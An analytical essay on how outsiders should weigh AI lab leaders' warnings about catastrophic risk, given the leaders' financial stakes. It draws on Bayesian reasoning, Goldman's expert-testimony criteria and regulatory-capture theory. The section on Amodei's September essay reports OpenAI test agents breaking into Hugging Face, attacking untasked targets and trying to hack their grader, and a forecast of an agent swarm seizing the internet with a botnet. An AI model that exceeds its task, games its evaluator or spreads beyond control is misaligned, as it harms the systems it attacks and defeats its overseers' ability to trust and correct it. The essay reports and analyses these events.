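# Do AI lab leaders' safety warnings count as evidence, and how should outsiders weigh testimony from people with a financial stake?

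## What the lab leaders have said, and when a statement counts as evidence

Testimony is a statement offered to others as a reason to believe what it says. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, history or distant countries comes from testimony, and so does most of what the public knows about the newest AI models, which a handful of companies train in private. Since 2023, lab leaders (the chief executives and founders of the companies that train the most capable models) have said that AI could do catastrophic harm. Some of their warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

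These speakers are also interested parties, because they gain or lose money, power or standing depending on whether people believe them. Lab leaders raise capital on the promise that their models will be powerful, and they lobby over rules that will bind both them and their competitors. These interests alone don't show whether a warning is sound. An outsider can also look into what exactly the speaker claimed and whether the speaker would have said it even if it were false. Some listeners skip these questions and conclude that the warnings are advertising, or a bid for regulation that keeps newcomers out. Others skip them and reason that nobody would criticize their own product without meaning it.

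### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and hundreds of researchers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, had already signed an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause. That summer Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people could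 misuse AI "on a grand scale", above all in biology. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that testimony against him three years later.

The warnings became longer and more specific in 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without any assurance that its institutions were mature enough to wield it. He also criticized "doomerism", his word for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis published an essay that month warning that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them.

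On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to slow the pace of improvements to its models. The essay followed two departures from Anthropic over safety. One of those who left, Joe Benton, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to match one of his commitments, and Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to the Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward", according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported.

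The newest statement in the series is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. It proposed principles for legislation and repeated his view that a halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic listed its shares the same month, on 19 November according to Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*).

The May 2023 statement gives no mechanism, date or probability. It ranks one risk against others, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would show it was wrong. Amodei's September essay is much easier for an outsider to assess, because he commits to specific claims in it.

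### Five kinds of claim in one essay

In an essay of about three thousand words, Amodei reports incidents, describes what AI systems can do now, makes a forecast with dates, discusses the chance of catastrophe and recommends policy. His inside knowledge is deep on some of these subjects and close to worthless on the rest, so his claims need to be judged separately.

The incident Amodei relies on most happened at a competitor. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader", the software that scored their performance. He has little private knowledge of these events. He links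 to a public investigation that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, published on 26 August. He speaks as an insider only when he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In general, insiders know more about incidents because they have the full logs and know how many cases never became public. An outsider who learns that something happened once doesn't know how often it nearly happened. The report also includes some interpretation. The logs can show which commands the agents ran and which messages they exchanged, but the claim that they formed a "fanatically devoted collective" is an interpretation, and two careful people could interpret the same logs differently.

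Amodei also makes a claim about the present. He writes that since roughly the summer, AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he says it is starting to happen across the industry. Insiders have their greatest advantage over outsiders on this question, because Anthropic's staff use models months before the public does and can measure how much of their own engineering those models perform. Outsiders have only release dates, benchmark scores and whatever figures the company decides to publish. A qualified person with access could check the claim this week, and Amodei's proposed "embedded evaluators", third parties with the access of an employee, would be able to do so. Until they report, the public has mostly the company's word. Amodei also acknowledges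 how much insiders don't know, writing that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models", a passage that TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* highlights.

Headlines focused on Amodei's forecast. He worries that "in 6–12 months" (March to September 2027, counting from publication) a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Press accounts differed slightly from the original. The Los Angeles Times reported him as warning that AI could be capable of leading such a swarm, and Sharma refers to "large parts of the internet" where Amodei refers to all of it. Amodei's wording is weaker than either in one respect, because he presents the forecast as a worry.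 He also makes it conditional on the swarm having greater capabilities than the July agents and a similar degree of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of ends its developers did not intend.

Even with its dates, this forecast is only half checkable. If a botnet of that size appears in the summer of 2027, he was right, but if none appears, he can fairly reply that he spoke of what a swarm *could* do and that safeguards or luck prevented it. A proper test would measure capability directly, by running the best agents of mid-2027 on a large simulated network and recording how far they spread. A chief executive has seen unreleased models and knows which training runs come next, which is a real advantage in forecasting the first few months of the window. That advantage presumably shrinks towards the end, when the outcome depends on models that nobody has trained yet and on how defenders respond.

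Amodei describes the chance of catastrophe in words rather than numbers. He says a more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage", and that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In November he rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. The risks depend on what developers and governments do, he wrote, and with the right choices "we can make them very small". Insiders have relevant knowledge, such as how their models behave in alignment tests and how often safeguards fail. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so an executive's estimate is still a judgement, though one informed by this knowledge. Outcomes will hardly test that estimate either, because the absence of a catastrophe is compatible with a risk of 2 per cent or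 40 per cent, and if the risk depends on precautions, anyone can credit a good outcome to them.

Amodei's policy has three steps: embedded evaluators at every leading company; coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, for which they would need government support; and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The November essay turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A recommendation is partly a judgement about values, and running an AI company confers no special authority on values. An insider can say what evaluators would need to see, or what would be lost in a slowdown. Outsiders can assess much of the rest without deciding whether to trust the insider. For example, the New Indian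 Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects to Amodei's use of the SALT arms treaties as a model for the speed limit. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

In the essay, Anthropic also immediately committed to the first step, whatever its competitors did. By November, Amodei had written that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz mentions "somewhat embedded evaluators" at OpenAI. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps this promise far more easily than they can check Amodei's claims about the future of the internet.

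### What makes a statement evidence

In ordinary speech "evidence" often means something close to proof, and in that sense no executive's warning is evidence of much. Probability theory offers a more useful definition. A statement is evidence for a claim if the speaker would be more likely to make it were the claim true than were the claim false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim true) ÷ P(statement | claim false)

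The vertical bar reads "given that". The ratio enters into a rule for changing one's mind, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing the statement, and the posterior is the probability they should give it afterwards. The prior is written here as odds, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the listener's probability unchanged, which means the statement is not evidence, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against the claim. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the same ratio to the opinions of specialists.

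Suppose a mechanic servicing a car tells the driver that her brake pads are worn and offers to replace them. Suppose also, with figures invented for illustration, that one car in five of that age needs new pads, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The mechanic recommends new pads for 90 per cent of the cars that need them and, because he earns money on the job, for 30 per cent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4. His recommendation should therefore raise the driver's estimate that she needs new pads from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, but she still should not be sure.

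Suppose an inspector who sells no brake pads says the same thing. If he wrongly faults only 5 per cent of sound pads, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 82 per cent. If the driver instead learns that the first mechanic recommends new pads to every customer, his ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to 20 per cent. The same words change the probability by different amounts because it depends on how often the speaker would say them about sound brakes.

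A statement's likelihood ratio can fall towards 1 in two ways. The speaker may be strategic, saying whatever serves his interests regardless of what he believes. Or he may be sincere but hold a belief that no longer depends on the facts, in which case his sincerity is of little use to the listener. Goldman allows for the second case when he notes that interests can distort an expert's opinions and make them less accurate "even if sincere". Much of the public argument over lab leaders is about whether they mean what they say. That matters, but a listener who decided that they do would still have to ask how they came to believe it.

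The ratio also varies by claim, even when the speaker is the same. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident adds almost nothing for someone who has read METR's report, because he would presumably have repeated METR's findings whether or not they were correct. His statement about how much work models do inside Anthropic could be quite informative, because he is in a position to know. How informative it is depends on what he would have said if progress had been ordinary, which outsiders cannot observe. For claims about the chance of catastrophe, the ratio is probably closer to 1 than for either kind of factual report, because even a well-placed executive's belief could differ greatly from the true risk without anything happening to correct it.

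Some philosophers would trust speakers more by default. Tyler Burge, whose view Goldman discusses, holds that a person may accept what others present as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. That seems right for asking the way to the station. But as Goldman points out, it gives no guidance when speakers with comparable credentials contradict one another, since a listener cannot accept both. Speakers disagree in this way about AI risk, so a listener has to decide whom to believe based on what they can find out about each speaker.

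### Motives, and what they leave untouched

The driver in the garage can also ask the mechanic to take off the wheel and show her the brake pad. If she can see that the lining is nearly gone, his commission no longer matters, because she can tell for herself that she needs new pads.

Logicians call it a circumstantial ad hominem to reject an argument because the speaker's circumstances give him a reason to make it. This is a fallacy when the listener can check the argument's premises, because a motive cannot make a true premise false or a valid inference invalid. It is not a fallacy when the speaker asks to be taken at his word. His motive then bears directly on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely he would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false, so ignoring the motive would be careless. Goldman uses the term "direct argumentative justification" for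 the first situation, in which a hearer gains grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion, and so has grounds for believing the conclusion itself. He warns that laypeople seldom get that far with experts, because only specialists can assess so many of the premises.

Amodei's case for slowing down is a mixture of this kind. He argues, roughly, that agents in a test attacked targets nobody had given them, that capabilities are growing so fast that a similar swarm could do far greater damage within a year, and that safety work will not catch up without a slowdown. He concludes that companies should slow down. Outsiders can check the first premise, and his stake in Anthropic has no bearing on it. The second and third depend largely on what he has seen inside the company and his judgement of where it leads, so a reader may reasonably give his word less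 weight there because of that stake. A sensible discount therefore differs between premises, and its size depends on which way his interests push him, which is less obvious than his admirers or critics tend to assume.

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel in favour of Anthropic and other established companies. That doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, which could be real even if pacing did create a cartel. The prediction that compliance costs would stifle new companies is a serious argument about the policy, though, and a reader can test it by checking which companies an actual bill covers. Amodei writes of regulation that targets "all US frontier AI companies", and whether a start-up would count as one depends on how the bill is drafted.

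Critics from the opposite camp can also shift from a leader's argument to his motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the dangers are greater than Amodei allows. He objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small, and adds that Amodei "has to take this position" because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. The lack of argument weakens Amodei's case, whereas his motive only gives readers a reason to look for such a gap.

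Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, handles the distinction better than most. He often dissects technology executives' manifestos and does not want Amodei in charge of anything so important. Still, he fully agrees with Amodei's premise that commercial competition makes the risks worse, for reasons he had already argued for years. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while its chief executive called for restraint. He then grants for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine, and asks whether it follows that the industry should police itself. It does not follow, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

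The rule also applies to speakers with nothing to gain, since they can still reason badly. When researchers resign from a lab, perhaps giving up money to do so, that is some evidence of their sincerity, but their forecasts need support like everybody else's.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Listeners who can't check a speaker's premises have to judge the speaker. Goldman asked how novices could have good reasons to trust one supposed expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

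Even when a novice cannot follow the experts' arguments, she can take it as an inconclusive sign of greater knowledge if one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He distrusts more superficial signs, such as quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. The same caution applies to chief executives who regularly testify before legislatures and give interviews. Whether Amodei answers the objection about verifying a speed limit matters more than how fluently he talks about it.

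Agreement among lab leaders strengthens their warnings only if each leader reached the conclusion independently and might have reached a different one. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei compete for the same customers and staff, and in September 2026 they said much the same thing within days of each other. Goldman's analysis shows why counting the experts who agree can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. The same holds for any second expert who would have echoed the first just as readily if the first had been wrong.

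Goldman counts credentials, professional standing and the ratings that qualified people give one another as appraisal from third parties. With lab leaders, it is hard to say which subjects they are experts in. Amodei started his career as a biologist, has worked in AI since 2014 and was involved in research on its risks by 2016, so he has considerable standing on how models behave. He does not have the same standing on antitrust law or negotiations with Beijing, on which his essay also makes recommendations. Appraisers can also have ties to the labs. The American Conservative objects that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine does not identify an error in METR's report, so the objection is itself circumstantial. It is a reason to give less weight to claims that rest only on METR's word,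 but it does not weaken the published logs and reasoning.

On the effect of interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Friedberg and colleagues found that 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs or framed questions in a way that favoured them. Goldman adds that information about interests is among the easiest for a novice to obtain, though it helps her choose between experts only when one side has a markedly stronger interest than the other. Often neither side in the argument over AI does, because chip makers and investors who call the danger imaginary also have money at stake.

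Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be the best evidence a novice can have. He imagines someone who states in 2000 that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can judge the statement when it is made, but anyone can check it on the day. Someone who is repeatedly right on questions with too many possible answers for luck to explain it must know something that others do not. Dated forecasts by lab leaders will become checkable in the same way, and earlier ones already have. Forecasts of extinction are the exception, because nobody would be left to score them. For those, a track record can only show how good a speaker is on the smaller predictions along the way.

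Not everyone thinks that laypeople can do this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople shouldn't try to settle the disputed question themselves, because the experts' training gives them too large an edge, but it recommends giving up the problem he set. The criticism is strongest when a layperson has only two experts' confident claims to go on. A lab leader's warning usually comes with more to go on, such as incident reports that other people have investigated and promises that the company keeps or breaks.

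Goldman did not claim that his list was complete. He was thinking mainly of experts who give opinions in court or in print, and for people who run companies the list leaves out some of the most useful evidence. Lab leaders also decide whether to delay a product or give up revenue. If such a decision would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the warning, it is stronger evidence that the leader believes it than the warning itself. Leaders speak to several audiences, including investors, and a company selling shares must by law tell investors what could go wrong. Outsiders can compare what leaders say to each audience.

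## Working out which way each speaker's interests push

The mechanic earns more commission when a driver believes that her brake pads are worn, so his interests push him only toward saying that they are. A lab leader's interests are less clear. If people believe that AI is dangerous, his company might gain investors, helpful rules or protection in court, but it might also face hostile rules, lawsuits and lost customers. To judge how readily he would give a false warning, an outsider has to work out whether the gains or the losses are likely to matter more to him.

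### Why a company might exaggerate the danger

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collected the motives that critics allege in order to reject them. The simplest is advertising, on the reasoning that a model clever enough to kill everybody must be clever enough to do an office's paperwork. The columnist Manu Joseph, in *Why artificial intelligence may be a better judge of what’s worthy*, hears "a bit of bragging" in such admissions of danger, and jokes that Meta's AI was in disgrace until it also managed to hack somebody.

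Alexander says the most popular explanation is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. If legislators conclude that only a few trusted companies can handle a dangerous product, those companies will face less competition. Other critics think leaders talk about extinction to draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions or the copying of writers' work.

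A share sale is another possible motive. Anthropic was preparing one when Amodei published his September essay, and investors will pay more for shares in a company if they think its product will transform the world. A warning can also protect the company legally, because investors who lose money find it harder to sue over a danger that the company listed among the "risk factors" in its prospectus, the document in which it offers its shares. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to Anthropic, cites a CNBC report that the company's filing would list public backlash against AI among those risks.

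### Why a company might keep quiet

Each of these benefits has a matching drawback for the company. Legislators who take a warning seriously may write rules the company dislikes or ban its product. Frightened voters may oppose its data centres. A bank that reads about agents breaking into another company's systems may delay giving agents access to its own. If investors expect any of this, the company's shares are worth less.

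A warning that protects a company against a charge of concealment can also help an injured person show that the company foresaw the harm and went ahead anyway. A cautious lawyer would therefore want the prospectus to state the danger in flat language, but would probably not want the chief executive to publish an essay about it.

Industries facing this conflict have usually played down the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), by a group made up mostly of philosophers, gives the standard examples of tobacco and energy, whose executives minimized the risks of their products. The comparison suggests that warnings from AI companies are unusual and deserve some attention for that reason. But it is imperfect, because causing more cancer does not make a cigarette better, while the skills that would make an AI agent a dangerous hacker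 also make it a useful programmer. An AI company can therefore boast about its product while warning against it, which a tobacco company could not do.

### Three tests for an alleged motive

People can find a motive for almost any statement, but a motive weakens a warning only if it would have led the speaker to give the same warning even if there were no danger. To judge this, an outsider can ask whether a message that risked less for the speaker would have achieved the same end, and who would gain from the rules the speaker requests.

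| Alleged motive | Same words without danger? | Cheaper message available? | Who gains from the rules requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the product look powerful | In part: it explains talk of power better than admissions of disobedience | Yes: demonstrations and test scores | Nobody in particular, since advertising needs no rules |
| Keeping rivals out | Yes, if legislators would believe it | Perhaps: an appeal to national security | Established companies, if small rivals must bear the same costs |
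| Drawing attention from present harms | Yes | Yes: talk of medical cures | All AI companies, if legislators neglect present harms |
| Pleasing investors | In part: investors like power and dislike restrictions | Yes: revenue figures | Existing shareholders, if the rules protect market share |
| Legal cover | In part: lawyers also disclose remote dangers | Yes: the prospectus | The companies, if following the rules becomes a defence in court |

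The wish to advertise is a poor explanation for warnings about misalignment. Customers want an agent that is powerful and does what it is told, so Amodei's account of the July agents, and his admission of milder incidents at Anthropic, would worry them. Advertising better explains vague remarks about "almost unimaginable power".

Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real, and research on public messaging partly supports him. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on communication and policy, tested messages about AI and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. A company that only wanted voters to demand regulation would have done better to talk about unemployment. However, that message would invite rules on the products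 it sells today, and a company seeking regulatory capture may only need to persuade a few legislators. Executives also misjudge their audiences. And one speech can serve several purposes, so a warning that is an inefficient way to achieve any one of them could still have been attractive for all of them together.

Some selfish motives should not count against a warning, because the speaker would have them only if he believed in the danger. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, thinks readers should first ask how a warning profits the people who give it. He also points out that AI could cause many catastrophes short of extinction that would "almost certainly wipe out the company immediately responsible". An executive who feared that outcome would have a selfish reason to want rules, including rules for competitors, because an accident at one of them could turn the public against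 the whole industry.

Axios reported in October that executives were already preparing for such an accident. According to *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026), which relays the report, they expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, and want to influence the rules that politicians turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. If the report is right, the executives are protecting their own interests and also believe their own warnings, at least about cyberattacks.

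### Stigler's railways and Yandle's bootleggers

The suspicion that companies welcome regulation for their own benefit comes from a body of economic theory usually traced to George Stigler's 1971 paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation." As the legal scholar James Kwak recounts, Stigler wrote that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can do things for a company that the company cannot do for itself, such as barring new competitors from its market. A few companies each gain a great deal from such a rule, so they pay for lobbyists and political donations, while millions of customers each lose so little that few resist.

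Stigler tested the idea on American states' weight limits for trucks. He found that the limits tended to be tighter where trucks threatened the railways' business more. Legislators had respectable reasons to set limits, namely safety and road damage, but the strictness of the limits also followed the railways' interests. Critics such as Cass Sunstein object that many regulations do not fit the model, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Its defenders reply that the strong cases stand despite the counterexamples, and cite the licences that states require of barbers. ProMarket concluded a series of essays on Stigler's paper by warning readers not to infer that all regulation results from capture just because capture exists.

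In his 1983 paper "Bootleggers and Baptists," Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained why respectable reasons matter so much. His example was laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell to people who can't buy legally that day. Politicians can repeat the Baptists' argument in public while the bootleggers provide money and quiet support. A law that both groups support is more likely to pass and to last than one supported by only one of them.

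The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in 2023, describing safety advocates as Baptists and the chief executives who would profit from regulation as bootleggers. The model is useful for predicting which laws will pass, but not for judging whether the advocates are right about the harm, because they could be right even if others profit from the law. An AI executive could also fit both roles, fearing the technology and knowing that certain rules would benefit him.

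David Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, pointed out that anyone who accuses an industry of capture, in the sense of turning policy away from the public interest, needs some idea of what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. This is difficult because almost anyone can describe almost any policy as being in the public interest. For AI, it also depends on whether the danger is real, which is the question in dispute. A legislature with no ties to industry might well require outside auditors if the danger is real, but if it is imaginary, the requirement is a waste that helps whoever can best afford it. A critic who cites the requirement as proof that the danger is a pretext has therefore assumed the conclusion.

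### Who gains from the proposed rules

Outsiders can make more progress by looking at particular rules. Amodei asked for outside evaluators at the leading companies. Townhall objects that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb and a start-up cannot. In an invented example, an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one earning $100 million. If the law applied to both, the audit would be a serious barrier for the smaller company.

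Auditors would gain work and influence. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, shares The American Conservative's suspicion of METR, an evaluator Amodei named as an example. Sacks calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, pay for much of the advocacy that demands regulation, and infers that the owners are arranging a favourable regulator. Rich people worried about AI would also have put money into both a company they considered careful and groups that campaign for safety, so the overlap is consistent with either explanation. The overlap is still a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators and for someone other than the audited company to pay them. The accusation would be much stronger if Anthropic supported auditors only as long as it could select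 them.

Townhall also points out that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more the more harm its products did. The omission is mildly suspicious. But liability is a poor substitute for prevention when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so a sincere person might also have left it out and focused on audits.

A law might set a size threshold, so that it applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Townhall predicts that Anthropic would get through a federal approval process of this kind and that start-ups would not. But most start-ups would not have to apply, because a threshold normally exempts developers below it. The barrier would affect a newcomer about to train a model as large as Anthropic's. If its training run cost $1 billion, the imaginary $20 million audit would add 2 per cent to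 that cost. That is unlikely to stop it, although a long wait for approval could hurt far more. A low threshold, or one that stayed fixed while ordinary models grew, would eventually catch small companies too. Critics and supporters of a bill should therefore argue about where the threshold is set and who may change it.

Requests to let competitors coordinate deserve the most suspicion. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint decision to release better products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel".

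The companies have a motive for agreeing to slow down that is unrelated to danger. Townhall reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and that OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. Each has to keep paying for larger training runs because its rivals do. A shared limit on the pace of development would let all of them spend less without falling behind. Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit in the previous year, can afford to keep spending for longer. By Townhall's account, its open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. That gap would remain if a rule slowed everyone equally, but Meta could catch up if the rule applied only to the most advanced models.

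But a sincere executive would need the same permission. If he slowed down alone, less careful competitors would overtake him, and if he privately agreed with them to slow down, he could end up in court. The request for permission is about as likely whether or not the danger is real, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The terms of the proposed agreement are better evidence. A cartel would have little use for an agreement that covered only safety tests and the speed of training, put government officials in the room, had an expiry date and ruled out discussion of prices or customers.

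Many people on both the right and the left are suspicious of the companies' proposals. The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the regulations originated with big business. Timothy Noah (2026), in the left-leaning New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls it foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. As with Karpf's objection to self-policing, someone can hold this position without deciding whether the leaders are sincere.

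### What researchers have found about capture

Two studies looked at how AI companies try to influence regulation, and neither found that demanding strict rules was their main method. For one of them, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Experts named agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13.

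Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to care about protecting a market. That reason is less convincing now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument. A former congressional aide described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the government to turn its existing practices into law, so that competitors have to catch up while it changes nothing. Experts also pointed to an actual dispute over thresholds during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, in which companies wanted higher thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

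The interviews record what a small sample of informed people, recruited partly through the researchers' acquaintances, thought in early 2024. Most did not think that US AI policy had been captured by then. Wei and colleagues also note that accusations of capture can serve the accuser's interests. Their examples include statements by Andreessen and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then resolved disagreements through discussion. They counted 249 instances. The most common pro-industry argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per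 cent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 per cent.

These counts describe what journalists reported, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two researchers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles affected the counts too. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles the team's own experts had collected, but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters.

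*The Black Box Problem* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, cited this research as part of the case against the September warnings, saying that the list included "hyping the dangers of technology". The entry in the researchers' table is "hyping technologies", which they explain as promoting what AI can do without evidence. A separate entry covers companies that hide or minimize risks. The list does include "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful, and a critic could fairly apply that to a warning that no action follows.

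### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the dispute between researchers who study present harms and those who worry about losing control of AI. The first group complained that attention and money were going to speculation, and the second disputed that this imbalance existed.

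Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the complaint as a formal argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so they examined whether the premises are true. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

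Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry more simply. Executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, as executives in other industries were before anyone discussed extinction by AI. As for politicians, California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs between present and future risks.

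Some of their evidence is thin. For instance, they mention that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator unacceptable, but he said so after a public scandal, when he could hardly have avoided the subject. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. They lay out the argument premise by premise, so readers can check it without relying on his neutrality.

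Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, although not every experiment included all three ratings.

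Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 respectively, though the increase in the third experiment could be chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

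In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction (p = 0.051), and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Overall, the experiments suggest that reading a few such headlines is unlikely to make people care much less about present harms.

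They cannot show what effect years of coverage have, or whether a legislative committee that spends its spring on extinction risk has time left for biased hiring software. Lab leaders may also have tried to distract people and failed. But distraction now looks like a weak explanation for their warnings, because experienced executives would have had to keep using a method for years with little sign that it works.

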